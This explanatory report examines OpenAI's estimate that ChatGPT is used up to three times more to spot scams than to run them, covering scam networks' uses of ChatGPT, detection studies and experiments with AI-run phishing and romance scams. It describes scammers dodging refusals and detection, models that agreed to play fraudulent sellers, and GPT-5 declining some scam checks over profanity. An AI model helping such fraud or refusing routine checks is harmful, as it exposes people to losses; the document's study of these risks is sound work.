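# OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT is used to spot scams more often than to run them

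## What OpenAI claimed in October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, estimated in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that people were using ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than they were using it "for scams." This report calls that estimate the three-to-one ratio. A scammer can have a chatbot write a persuasive message in a language he does not speak, and the person who receives the message can ask a chatbot what is wrong with it.

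The document is one of OpenAI's threat reports, which describe groups of accounts the company has banned for abuse. The series began in February 2024 and had covered more than 40 networks by October 2025, including hackers, covert propaganda operations and scammers. OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team tracks down these networks. Seven people signed the October report, including Ben Nimmo, the team's principal investigator, and Jack Stubbs, a former Reuters correspondent who leads the team's work on scams. Fewer than five of the report's 37 pages are about scams.

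A scam check here means a user asking a chatbot whether a message, call, offer or website is a scam, for example by pasting in a suspicious text, uploading a screenshot or describing a strange phone call. In the October report's only example, an OpenAI investigator received a text message from scammers posing as TikTok recruiters and gave ChatGPT a screenshot, which it correctly identified as a scam. Stubbs told a similar story in a talk that month about a message promising easy money for simple tasks. According to *Event Recap* (Dreazen, 2025), written for OpenAI's own forum site, Stubbs had received that message himself, and ChatGPT pointed to its urgent language, suspicious links and requests for deposits. In both stories the user was a professional investigator, and neither shows how often ordinary users get a correct answer.

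### Three appearances in two weeks

OpenAI first published the ratio in late September, more than a week before the report came out, in *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, an issue of its newsletter The Prompt. The newsletter credited Stubbs with the estimate that for every "scammer attempt to misuse ChatGPT," three people were using it to protect themselves. It also gave a count of around 15 million scam-check messages a month.

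On October 1, Stubbs spoke to the OpenAI Forum, a community of outside experts that the company runs. In the transcript, posted as OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), he gave the figure in two different units. He first estimated that ChatGPT had "up to three times as many scam detection interactions" as interactions with scammers. He then gave the newsletter's version, "in more accessible terms," of three people protecting themselves for every attempt by a scammer. He said the estimate came from analysis his team had done "over the last couple of weeks," but he did not explain the method.

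The threat report followed on October 7, with the ratio in both the executive summary and the chapter on scams.

| Date (2025) | Where | Protective side | Scam side | "Up to"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late September | Newsletter | People protecting themselves | Attempts by scammers | No |
| October 1 | Talk, first version | Scam-detection interactions | Interactions with scammers | Yes |
| October 1 | Talk, second version | People protecting themselves | Attempts by scammers | No |
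| October 7 | Threat report | Uses to identify scams | Uses "for scams" | Yes |

Counting interactions is different from counting people. One scam worker who uses ChatGPT to translate messages all afternoon may account for a hundred interactions, as many as a hundred people who each ask about one suspicious text. A three-to-one ratio of interactions could therefore correspond to a much higher ratio of people. The report's word, "used," could refer to either. The version about interactions is probably closest to what OpenAI measured, since Stubbs introduced the version about people as a simpler way of putting it.

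"Up to" makes three the top of a range, and OpenAI did not give the bottom. The newsletter and the second version from the talk present three as the estimate rather than the maximum. The report's "three times more often" could be read strictly as four to one, but the talk's "three times as many" clearly means three to one.

Alongside the ratio, OpenAI wrote that in every scam operation it had disrupted since its previous threat report, it had also seen ChatGPT help people correctly identify the scams and advise them on safety. Stubbs was more specific in his talk, saying that people had independently used the chatbot to identify "that same scam." So the sender and the recipient of a scam message can both consult ChatGPT about it. The claim is weak evidence of protection, though, because one correct answer to one wary recipient per operation would satisfy it. OpenAI did not say how many of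 these checks it had seen or how many, if any, ChatGPT got wrong.

### What the scammers did with ChatGPT

The case studies best show what OpenAI meant by "used for scams." In the three months before the report, the company banned networks that likely originated in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Its investigators divide the typical scam into a "ping," the first contact with a stranger; a "zing," which stirs up enthusiasm or panic; and a "sting," which extracts money or valuable information.

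Stubbs illustrated the stages with a case from OpenAI's June 2025 threat report, a network very likely based in Cambodia that OpenAI had named Operation Wrong Number. The ping was a text message offering pay for trivial work, such as liking social media posts. The scammers used ChatGPT to write these messages and translate them into several languages. For the zing, they sent anyone who replied invented testimonials and faked screenshots of earnings, and occasionally a small real payment to win trust. In the sting, the target had to pay a deposit, a handling fee or a supposed tax to collect the rest of the money. The scammers disappeared when they judged that they had got all they could.

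The networks in the October report worked similarly. Operations in Cambodia and Nigeria posed as investment firms, with websites, online advertisements and fake trading experts who invited people into private chat groups. They tried to get these people to pay into trading platforms that did not exist. The scammers used OpenAI's models mainly to write and translate messages, to fill their websites and social media accounts, and to do basic research. Stubbs gave the example of looking up a teacher's annual salary in a particular country.

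One Cambodian operation went further and had ChatGPT write detailed biographies of fictitious investment experts and employees, then social media messages in their voices. When targets replied, the scammers often pasted the replies into ChatGPT and asked it to continue the conversation in character. Another operation sent bulk text messages to American phone numbers, including an OpenAI investigator's. The messages led to WhatsApp groups in which half a dozen accounts discussed investing, one as the expert and the others as investors of varying experience and confidence. The scammers had written every part and translated the whole conversation from Chinese in one block. After WhatsApp banned the groups, they generated messages blaming a competitor for false reports.

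A Nigerian operation asked ChatGPT for step-by-step advice on using social media ads to reach wealthy people in Latin America and on hiding its own location. It also asked ChatGPT to check its proposed ads against a platform's terms of service.

The scam center in Myanmar used ChatGPT both for its schemes and to run the office. Staff had it organize schedules, draft internal announcements, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage the accounts. Some asked it about the criminal penalties for people caught running online scams.

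The scammers' requests covered all parts of their work, from the first text message to staff schedules. Most were simple, such as translation, and many fell into what OpenAI calls the gray zone, where a request looks the same whether its purpose is innocent or criminal. OpenAI concluded that every scam operation it had banned that year used AI primarily to work faster and at larger scale.

### How the press repeated the figure

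Much of the coverage narrowed the claim. Scripps News' *‘Evolution, not revolution’* reported that people use ChatGPT to identify scams three times more often than "to create them." SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025), published on the day of the report, used almost the same wording. Both dropped the "up to" before "three times." "Create" is also narrower than "used for" because it suggests writing the messages that lure victims, and leaves out the dormitory lists and much of the translation.

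Headlines were even further from OpenAI's claim. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* kept "up to" in its text, but the rest of its headline was "Says ChatGPT Flags More Scams Than It Fuels." OpenAI had compared uses of ChatGPT, not numbers of scams. One scam worker using it for an afternoon can support a fraud with hundreds of targets. Geekflare's *AI Is Catching More Scammers Than Helping Them* was less accurate still, since a person who asks about a text message may protect her money without catching the scammer. In CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the reporter Derek B. Johnson quoted the sentence accurately, including "up to", and presented it as the company's estimate.

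Journalists had some excuse for dropping the "up to." It is also missing from the summary that OpenAI posted above the transcript of Stubbs's talk and from Dreazen's account two days later.

### The campaign around the figure

OpenAI released the ratio while encouraging more people to check for scams with ChatGPT. On September 26 it had announced a multi-year program with AARP, the American association for older people, and its Older Adults Technology Services, which helps them with digital tools. OpenAI's *Partnering with AARP to help keep older adults safe online* (2025) described plans including nationwide training, privacy courses and an annual survey of how older adults use AI. The first product was a video, OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT to Spot Scams* (2025), in which Stubbs explains common warning signs and shows how to get a quick opinion on a message. The company recommended ChatGPT as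 a "second pair of eyes" but cautioned that it does not replace personal judgment. The collaboration was still going a year later, with OpenAI's *AI Skills Jam for Older Adults* advertising a free workshop in Miami for September 2026.

The newsletter that introduced the ratio also included polling to show why such a program might be needed. The pollster TrueDot surveyed 1,034 American adults on September 20 and 21, and found that 68% were worried about scams and 36% had used AI to help spot one. Older Americans were more worried (78%), but far fewer had used AI this way (16%). Still, 64% of the older group said they would be likely to use a free, simple tool for spotting scams, compared with 67% of all adults.

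Stubbs told his audience that this tool already exists and is free. He argued that giving everyone access to it would prevent far more harm than any number of bans on scammers, and in that context he called the ratio "a really compelling data point". OpenAI thus had both a commercial and a public-safety interest in the figure. That is a reason to want the counts behind it, though not evidence against it.

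### What became of the figure

OpenAI does not appear to have updated the ratio since. Its next threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), came out in February and would have been a natural place for a new estimate. It has two detailed scam cases and a longer explanation of ping, zing and sting, but no ratio and no count of scam checks. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published on July 31 about a single Cambodian network, also has neither figure. Their absence means less in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), a June report on Chinese propaganda that does not deal with scams, and in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), an August report on a Russian propaganda campaign.

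OpenAI's representatives kept making the broader point without the ratio. In December 2025 OpenAI joined the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, a non-profit that brings together companies, governments and consumer groups, and OpenAI's head of investigations, Will McCants, said that the company's tools were "increasingly good" at spotting scams. In March 2026 the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (2026) launched Scam.org, a site that uses OpenAI's models to check suspicious messages, and Stubbs said that "millions of people" already used ChatGPT to stay safe from scams. In an interview for Fox News' *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data*, he again described the three stages of a scam and named translation as the most common misuse.

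OpenAI has not withdrawn the claim. It reprinted the report's scam chapter as a separate web page, *Scam operations* (2025), which in December 2026 still presents three to one as the "current estimate," although the figure dates from autumn 2025. The page is dated October 1, 2025, six days before the report itself. The ratio may have changed since then, or OpenAI may have stopped calculating it.

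## What the usage counts can and cannot show

OpenAI published only two numbers about scams on ChatGPT, the three-to-one ratio and the newsletter's worldwide count of around 15 million scam-check messages a month. The company does not appear to have disclosed anything about the data apart from Stubbs's remark that his team had spent "the last couple of weeks" on the analysis, using "the current numbers."

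### What OpenAI left out

An outsider cannot tell whether the team examined all of ChatGPT's traffic or a sample, how it sorted messages into scam checks and scam use, or how often the sorting went wrong. The team did its work over a "couple of weeks", but the data may cover a different period. If that period was short, one large scam center starting or stopping work could have shifted the result.

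OpenAI did not define scam use either. It may have counted everything a scammer's account sent, including staff schedules, or only the messages used in a fraud. The newsletter's phrase, an "attempt to misuse ChatGPT," would include requests that the chatbot refused, while "used for scams" might not. The company also did not explain the "up to." Three could be the figure for the best week or for the broadest definition of a scam check.

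OpenAI has been much more open about its methods in other research. In September 2025, the month of the newsletter, a team drawn mostly from the company published *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which used an automated system to sort a representative sample of conversations. The sample held about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Here’s What People Actually Do With ChatGPT*, and no researcher saw the content of users' messages. The paper includes most of the instructions given to the language model that did the sorting, and an appendix describes how they were validated. OpenAI has a good reason to be more guarded about scams, since scammers could use a description of its detection methods to avoid them. But it could publish the dates, the two counts and the error rates without revealing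 much about those methods.

OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT is used to spot scams more often than to run them seems to have drawn no published rebuttal, and most coverage repeated it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East attributed the ratio to "internal signals" without further explanation. The best grounds for doubt come from OpenAI's own descriptions of how scammers use ChatGPT and how the company's investigators find them.

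### How rare both uses are

If OpenAI counted messages on both sides, and the 15 million are the scam checks in the ratio, the maximum ratio of three would imply a minimum of 5 million scam-use messages a month. A ratio of two would imply 7.5 million, and a ratio of one 15 million. OpenAI did not confirm either assumption, but the newsletter gave the two figures side by side.

Scam checks and scam use are both tiny parts of ChatGPT's traffic. Chatterji and colleagues counted 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users in July 2025. That is about 2.6 billion a day, or 77 billion over 30 days. The Harvard Gazette (2025) gives the same daily figure, and it fits the "more than 2.5 billion" that OpenAI (2025) announced that month. Scam checks were therefore about one message in 5,100, and scam use at least one in 15,400. At that rate, the average user would send a scam-check message about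 once every four years.

These activities are so rare that even a small error rate can produce more false positives than real cases. If an automated classifier wrongly labeled one innocent message in 10,000 as scam use, it would flag about 7.7 million a month, more than the entire count of 5 million.

Outsiders cannot check the ratio against the usage data that OpenAI has since made public. OpenAI built it from 100,000 randomly selected conversations per month from July 2024 to December 2025. At the rates above, a sample of 100,000 messages would contain about 19 scam checks and six or seven scam-use messages. The actual number of scam-use messages is probably even lower, because OpenAI excludes accounts it has banned.

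### Why scammers are harder to count

People who check for scams usually say so. The newsletter suggested asking "Does this look like a scam?", and a simple search for "scam" would find many such requests. Scammers rarely need to mention what they are doing. In the translation work Stubbs described to Fox News, a scammer has ChatGPT translate a victim's message and help with the reply, as plenty of honest people do with messages from customers or landlords.

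Such requests make up the gray zone. OpenAI wrote in the October report that a "meaningful share" of the abuse it finds falls there, but did not say how large a share. Refusals may lead offenders to make more of these requests. When ChatGPT turned down openly malicious requests from a group of Russian-speaking hackers, they asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. A scammer can similarly ask for a friendly message about investing without mentioning that the investment is fake.

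OpenAI says its investigators look for patterns of behavior rather than judging messages one at a time. Stubbs said in his talk, which OpenAI published, that they need this approach to stop scammers without disrupting legitimate users. The approach also solves part of the counting problem, because once investigators know that an account belongs to a scam center, they can count its translations and desk plans as scam use, however innocent each one looks.

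Investigators still have to find a scammer's account. A scam center that runs many accounts in the same way leaves a pattern, but a lone fraudster who translates a few messages a day may not. Scammers also try to avoid detection. Operations likely based in Cambodia told ChatGPT to leave out em dashes, the long dashes that many readers take as a sign of AI writing. After a ban, large scam centers often start again with slightly different habits.

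OpenAI sometimes needs another company's help to detect scams. Its investigation of the Cambodian network that it exposed in July 2026 began with a lead from WhatsApp, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *ChatGPT成诈骗工具，OpenAI重拳出击* (2026). The network ran investment, romance and gambling scams, and also used ChatGPT to draft internal notices and translate exchanges between staff. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI banned the accounts and blocked new registrations. Without the lead, a count of scam use might have missed all of this network's messages.

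### Correcting the ratio

If OpenAI missed some messages on either side, a simple formula gives the correction:

true ratio = 3 × (share of scam use counted) ÷ (share of scam checks counted)

If OpenAI counted every scam check but only a third of the messages used to run scams, the true number of scam messages would be 15 million instead of the 5 million it found, and the ratio of scam checks to scam messages would be one to one. The table shows this case and some others.

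| Share of scam checks counted | Share of scam use counted | True ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 3 |
| All | Half | 1.5 |
| All | A third | 1 |
| All | A tenth | 0.3 |
| Half | Half | 3 |
| Half | A third | 2 |
| Half | All | 6 |

If OpenAI missed the same share of uses to spot scams as of uses to run them, the errors don't change the ratio between the two. All the results are upper limits because they use a ratio of three, the top of OpenAI's range.

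A few thousand undetected scammers could eliminate the difference. A scam worker who sends ChatGPT 100 messages a day sends 3,000 a month, so about 1,700 such workers would account for the 5 million. Another 3,300 undetected workers sending messages at the same rate would bring the ratio down to one.

Under this formula, the ratio falls when OpenAI gets better at catching scammers. The company wrote in October that it had strengthened its detection since the previous report. If it now counts a larger share of scam use, a new estimate could be lower even if nobody has changed how they use ChatGPT.

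OpenAI may also have missed some scam checks. Someone who pastes in a letter from "the bank" and asks how to reply has not asked about a scam, even if ChatGPT warns her that it is one. The newsletter's own poll suggests there could be many such cases, since 36% of American adults said they had used AI to help spot a scam, which would be more than 90 million people. Americans send about 13% of ChatGPT's messages, by OpenAI's July figures. If they also send 13% of the scam checks, that is about 2 million a month. At that rate, 90 million people would need almost four years to send one each, and ChatGPT was not yet three years old.

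The poll asked about AI in general, so some of these people will have used tools other than ChatGPT. Americans may also check for scams more than other users do, and Chatterji and colleagues warn that people's reports of their own chatbot use may be biased. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the 15 million figure could be too low.

If OpenAI mistook some innocent use for scam use, the true ratio would also be higher. If 2 million of the 5 million messages came from honest translators and marketers, and the other counts were right, the ratio would be five. The true ratio would be lower if some of the scam checks came from people who were not protecting themselves. These may include a student writing an essay about fraud, or a scammer asking whether his own draft looks like a scam. The Nigerian operation did something close to this when it had ChatGPT review its ads against a platform's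 rules.

OpenAI's counts probably miss more scamming than scam-checking, because scammers, unlike people checking a message, have a reason to hide what they are doing. That would put the true ratio of scam-checking to scamming on ChatGPT below three to one. How far below is unknown, partly because OpenAI may have already allowed for scammers it had not caught.

### Messages, attempts and people

The arithmetic so far assumes that OpenAI counted messages both for spotting scams and for running them. Its statements also refer to people and attempts, and counting either of those instead could produce a very different result from the same data.

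Suppose each person who checks for scams sends three messages a month, and each scam worker sends 3,000. The 15 million messages checking for scams would then come from 5 million people, and the 5 million messages used to run scams would come from about 1,700. There would be roughly 3,000 people checking for every scam worker, compared with three messages to one. A count of people would look far better for OpenAI, but it would be a poor measure of fraud, since one full-time scammer can work on many targets.

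Counting attempts to defraud someone could reverse the result, because scammers send some of their texts in bulk. If one in a thousand of the 5 million scam-use messages produced a text that went to 10,000 phones, the total would be 50 million attempts, more than three for every scam-check message. Stubbs used "attempt" to mean an attempt to misuse ChatGPT. OpenAI cannot directly count attempts to defraud people. It wrote of the fake-job network from its June report that it "cannot independently verify activity that happens outside of our tools."

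### Scams on other companies' models

The ratio covers only ChatGPT, and OpenAI wrote in the October report that offenders were increasingly using several companies' models. Its examples were propagandists and hackers. A Russian propaganda operation had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed meant for other companies' video generators. A group of Chinese-speaking hackers, who used ChatGPT to write deceptive emails, asked it how to automate more of their work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Scammers can switch to other models just as easily, and OpenAI's count leaves out anything they do there.

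The ratio of scam-spotting to scamming is probably lower for all chatbots together than for ChatGPT. Leaving out other chatbots does not bias the ratio by itself, since people check for scams with those too, but scammers have more reason to leave ChatGPT. OpenAI bans the scammers it finds, and they can switch to a company that watches its users less closely or run a downloaded model on their own computers, where no company can monitor them. Someone with a suspicious text message has no such reason to switch. Each scammer who moves to another model after a ban also raises OpenAI's ratio, even if he defrauds as many people as before.

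## What controlled tests show about both uses

OpenAI's ratio includes scam checks even when ChatGPT's answer was wrong, and scam uses even when no one fell for the result. Researchers have separately tested how often chatbots recognize scams and how well AI-written messages work on people.

### Users who suspect nothing

F-Secure, a security company that sells scam protection, tested ChatGPT and Google's Gemini with questions from imaginary users who do not realize they may be dealing with a scammer. For *AI can answer almost anything. But can it spot a scam?*, F-Secure researcher Megan Squire used 35 scenarios, each written at four levels of detail. In one scenario, the user first asks how to use a Bitcoin ATM. At the second level, he says he wants to use it to pay a tax bill, and at the third, that he wants to avoid a penalty. At the fourth, he adds that a text message has just told him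 he owes the money.

Both chatbots answered every question several times, for a total of 840 responses. A third model, Anthropic's Claude, scored each response from 0 (help without any caution) to 4 (a warning first, then advice on staying safe). Claude was not told which chatbot had written a response or how strong the signs of a scam were, and its scores closely matched human judges' scores.

At the highest level, the chatbots flagged the scam about 95% of the time. They also gave warnings for about a fifth of the harmless questions, which Squire considers mostly good. F-Secure has a commercial interest in finding gaps in chatbots' protection, but it published its code and all the scored responses.

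The chatbots did much worse than average in some scenarios. In one, the user asked for the most efficient way to scratch the silver coating off 20 gift cards so that he could read them to a man on the phone. Scammers often collect money this way, yet both chatbots gave only scratching tips in every run. Another user asked about a work-from-home job "reshipping" goods, a common way to recruit people into moving the proceeds of crime. ChatGPT scored 0, 4 and 4 in three identical runs, so a real user, who would probably ask only once, might have got no warning.

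*Fraud-R1* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on fraudulent messages, emails and job ads. An AI model wrote 2,141 of these, based on 146 real cases. If the model under test asked for more details, it received a more persuasive version of the same scam. When acting as an adviser, GPT-4o (then ChatGPT's main model) recognized about 97% of fake services and online-relationship scams, but only 77% of fake job ads and 74% of phishing messages, which try to trick people into revealing information or clicking a harmful link. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo recognized 18% of the fake job ads, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized at least 95% of every type. The test included no genuine messages, so a model that called everything a scam would have got a perfect score.

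Unsuspecting users like these could benefit more from a warning than someone who is already suspicious, even though OpenAI may not count their questions as scam checks.

### Users who ask whether it is a scam

*Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (Lu and Butler, 2026), a University of Florida study, is the largest test of direct questions. Lu and Butler asked GPT-5 and three other models whether each of 175,430 text exchanges looked like a scam. The exchanges came from screenshots that people posted between 2020 and 2025 to Reddit forums about scams. GPT-5 wrongly judged 18.8% of them not to be scams, compared with 6.9% for Llama 3.3, an older Meta model. GPT-5 also refused to assess about 4%, for reasons such as profanity.

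Wrong-number scams, which begin with a friendly text apparently meant for someone else, were the hardest for all the models. Romance scams were also difficult. The models did much better on fake delivery notices and road-toll demands, which tend to follow templates.

GPT-5's true miss rate may be lower than 18.8%, because not everything people post to these forums is a scam. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani et al., 2026) examined 1,270 posts that users had tagged "Is this a scam?" in one of the same forums. It classified 716 as scams and 118 as genuine, and could not classify the other 436. GPT-5 also had to give a one-word verdict on text that software had extracted imperfectly from the screenshots, whereas an ordinary user could add details or ask a follow-up question.

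Lu and Butler found that Llama 3.3 flagged only 0.5% of ordinary conversations as scams. That was an easy test, since a real message from a bank looks much more like a scam than small talk does. Topcuoglu and colleagues used more realistic material, including screenshots of legitimate messages supplied by paid volunteers. The models labeled each of 2,742 samples "scam," "clean" or "uncertain." OpenAI's o1 caught 92% of the scams but recognized only 58% of the clean messages. GPT-4o caught 88% and recognized 33%. The models labeled some of the other clean messages "uncertain," so not all of them were false alarms.

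Other tests produced very different false-alarm rates. In *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026), GPT-4o wrongly flagged 38 of 1,426 harmless messages, or 2.7%, while Gemini flagged 351, or 25%. In *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026), ChatGPT-4 flagged 17.2% of legitimate messages and missed 7.3% of artificially generated scams. Giving it reference material on known scams cut its false alarms to 3.5%. In a study for the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organization, Bartell (2026) gave ChatGPT the same suspicious emails six times and found its scores highly inconsistent.

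Systems built to detect scams can do better. Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026) describe one in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*. Their detector verifies links and phone numbers and keeps a running summary of the conversation. It correctly classified 97.8% of 278 test conversations. ChatGPT has far less information when a person pastes in a single text.

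These academic tests all used models that OpenAI has since replaced with stronger ones, so ChatGPT may now make fewer mistakes. The results still show that a single accuracy figure for ChatGPT would mean little without data on what kinds of messages people check.

### What the errors cost

How useful an answer is also depends on what share of the checked messages are scams. Suppose people ask a chatbot about 1,000 messages, and it misses 7.3% of the scams and flags 17.2% of the genuine messages, as ChatGPT-4 did. The table compares the results when 10% of the messages are scams and when 86% are, the share among the Reddit posts that Topcuoglu and colleagues could classify.

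| | 100 scams in 1,000 | 860 scams in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Scams caught | 93 | 797 |
| Scams missed | 7 | 63 |
| Genuine messages flagged | 155 | 24 |
| Genuine messages cleared | 745 | 116 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 37% | 97% |
| Share of all-clears that are wrong | 1% | 35% |

When most messages are genuine, most of the chatbot's warnings are wrong. A user might ignore a real fraud alert from her bank or turn down a real job, and after several false alarms she may stop listening to the warnings. When most messages are scams, the warnings are reliable, but more than a third of the messages the chatbot calls safe are scams. Being wrongly told a message is safe can leave the user worse off than if she had never asked, because it removes the doubts she already had.

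ChatGPT's users could be closer to either case. People probably post only fairly suspicious messages on Reddit, but they may check more messages that are harmless with a chatbot, because asking it is private and takes a few seconds.

### Phishing emails written by AI

In September 2025, Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* reported a trial of AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers in California. The news agency ran the trial with Fred Heiding, a Harvard University researcher. Reporters generated several dozen emails with five chatbots and chose the nine that seemed most likely to fool people. Each volunteer received one to three of these.

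*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025), the fuller account of the trial, reports that 12 people, or 11%, clicked on a link. Nobody clicked on a link in the 33 emails written by ChatGPT, but with so few emails, the true click rate could still be as high as 10%. Reuters also warned that the trial was not meant to compare chatbots.

Reuters compared the 11% with a 5.8% success rate for millions of test phishing emails that clients of the security firm Proofpoint had sent to their employees. But the 11% is a share of people, many of whom received more than one email. Per email, the success rate in the Reuters trial was 4.5% (12 of 268), lower than Proofpoint's. The groups were too different to learn much about AI from either comparison.

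The trial shows that AI-written emails can fool some older people, but it does not measure uplift, which is how much more harm an offender can do with a tool than without it. Measuring uplift would require comparing the AI-written emails with emails written by people. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about emails, which Heiding and Lermen think may have made them more careful than usual.

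An earlier trial, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), did include human-written emails. Personalized emails written entirely by AI got 54% of recipients to click on a link, the same share as emails by human experts, compared with 12% for a control group's emails. Although AI only matched the experts, automation lets a scammer target many more people.

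In *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), a large university sent AI-written test emails to 4,477 people. About 12% clicked, but only 5.4% went on to enter data.

### AI in romance scams

The most striking result on the scammers' side comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025), an experiment on the middle stage of a romance scam, when the scammer builds trust before mentioning an investment. Twenty-two people chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. They thought both partners were human, but one was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The conversations stayed platonic, and the researchers told participants the truth afterward.

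Participants trusted the AI partner more overall than the human one (p = 0.007). They also felt significantly more emotional trust in it and connection to it, but the difference in how reliable the partners seemed was not statistically significant. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people), and the humans persuaded 18% (about four).

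A gap of six people is weak evidence for a general claim, and the two partners recommended different apps. The human partners were university recruits, not professional scammers. They had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular work, and Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers would probably do better. The participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, and one of them described it as "a very good listener." Some of its advantage may have come from patience and attention, which a scam worker managing dozens of conversations would struggle to match.

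The experiment tested the kind of conversation in which Lu and Butler found chatbots worst at detecting scams. A friendly chat with a stranger may contain no sign of fraud until the stranger brings up money. By then the target may trust him too much to ask a chatbot about him.

A more recent test used newer models but no human targets. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) gave ten models the role of a seller who collects a delivery fee for a free item that does not exist. Eight played the role in almost every conversation, and when a model did, the buyer paid 73% of the time. All 1,200 conversations cost at most $18. The cost is a more solid finding than the payment rate, because the buyer was another copy of the same model and nobody knows how closely its willingness to pay matches a person's.

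### From the laboratory to real fraud

None of the detection tests checked whether users took the chatbot's advice. Some evidence from another field suggests that people follow bad advice even when they distrust it. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), participants had to complete workplace security tasks, some of them with a chatbot that gave bad advice, such as turning off the screen lock. They completed 16 of 30 tasks using incorrect advice, and some did so despite rating their trust in the chatbot very low.

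A scam warning may be harder to follow than advice about a screen lock, since it can mean giving up a promised job or a relationship. In *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025), people rated a specialized scam-detection model 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness and a general one 1.8, but these survey ratings don't show whether anyone would refuse to pay. Phishing studies that rely on stated intentions have the same problem. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), for example, asks people what they would do with an email.

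The experiments on the scammers' side probably overstate a scammer's success in some ways and understate it in others. Gressel's participants had agreed to talk to their partners every day, whereas most strangers never answer a scammer's first text. But a real scammer has months to build trust and can keep trying new targets until someone responds.

A scammer also has to get the money. One of the volunteers who clicked in the Reuters trial, an 85-year-old retired physician, had given his card details to a real scammer the previous Christmas, but his bank blocked the $200 charge.

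## Whether chatbots increase or reduce fraud overall

A chatbot reduces fraud overall if it prevents more losses by helping people spot scams than it adds by helping scammers. A three-to-one ratio of scam checks to scam uses, even if accurate, would not show whether it does, because many people who check a message would never have paid, and many scam uses, such as assigning desks, bring in no extra victims.

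### A break-even calculation

The net effect depends on the number of uses, how often each kind changes the outcome, and how much money is at stake:

net losses prevented = (scam checks × share that prevent a loss × average loss prevented) − (scam uses × extra victims per use × average loss per extra victim)

Nobody has published how often a scam check prevents a loss or how often a scammer's use of a chatbot adds a victim, so these numbers are hypothetical. Suppose there are three scam checks for every scam use, one check in 1,000 prevents a loss, and each loss prevented is the same size as each loss caused. Then 3,000 checks prevent three losses, and the corresponding 1,000 scam uses cancel that benefit if they add three victims, or about one for every 333 uses. If they add more than three, the chatbot increases fraud overall.

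The table varies these assumptions. Its last column shows what break-even would mean for a scam worker who sends ChatGPT 3,000 messages a month.

| Scam checks per scam use | Checks that prevent a loss | Loss prevented, compared with loss added | Scam uses per extra victim at break-even | Extra victims per worker per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | Same | 333 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 in 100 | Same | 33 | 90 |
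| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Same | 1,000 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | A twentieth | 6,667 | 0.45 |

The size of the losses matters more here than whether the ratio is three or one. Most scams take fairly small sums. Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026), a survey of more than 5,100 adults for the non-profit Stop Scams Alliance, reports a median loss of $500. Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026) gives a median of $235 among Americans who had ever lost money to a scam or cyberattack. Investment scams, which several networks banned by OpenAI were running, cost their victims an average of $10,000 in 2025, according to The Daily Hodl (2026). If scam checks mostly prevent $500 losses while scam uses mostly add $10,000 ones, a scam worker would need only about one extra victim every two months to cancel out the benefit.

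The share of checks that prevent a loss is harder to guess. In Gallup's survey, 41% of adults said scammers targeted them daily, and about 6% had been victims in 2025. Even if the other adults received no scam messages, that comes to about 150 attempts per adult per year, of which fewer than one in 2,500 succeeded. So nearly all attempts fail without a chatbot's help. People probably check the more convincing messages, which would make a check more valuable than this rate suggests. But someone who checks is already suspicious and might not have paid anyway.

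### What ChatGPT added to real scams

ChatGPT adds to fraud only to the extent that it helps scammers more than the alternatives would, such as ordinary translation software, a bilingual colleague or another company's model. Similarly, a scam check adds protection only when the user would not have got the same warning elsewhere. Stubbs told Fox News that a trusted second source might be a relative, a colleague or a close friend.

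In February 2026, OpenAI described a scam it named Date Bait, which shows how AI might make scammers more effective. The scammers, very likely based in Cambodia, bought social media ads for a fake dating and escort service called Klub Romantis, aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted men who clicked and sent them to the messaging app Telegram. There, human workers and automated software pressed them to complete "missions" that cost money, such as buying a VIP card or covering a hotel deposit, ending with the largest payment, which the scammers called the "kill."

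ChatGPT also translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and wrote daily reports with an estimated kill value for each target. The automated receptionist did work that would otherwise have taken many employees. Together, the translation and the receptionist could have let the operation reach more men than it could afford to before.

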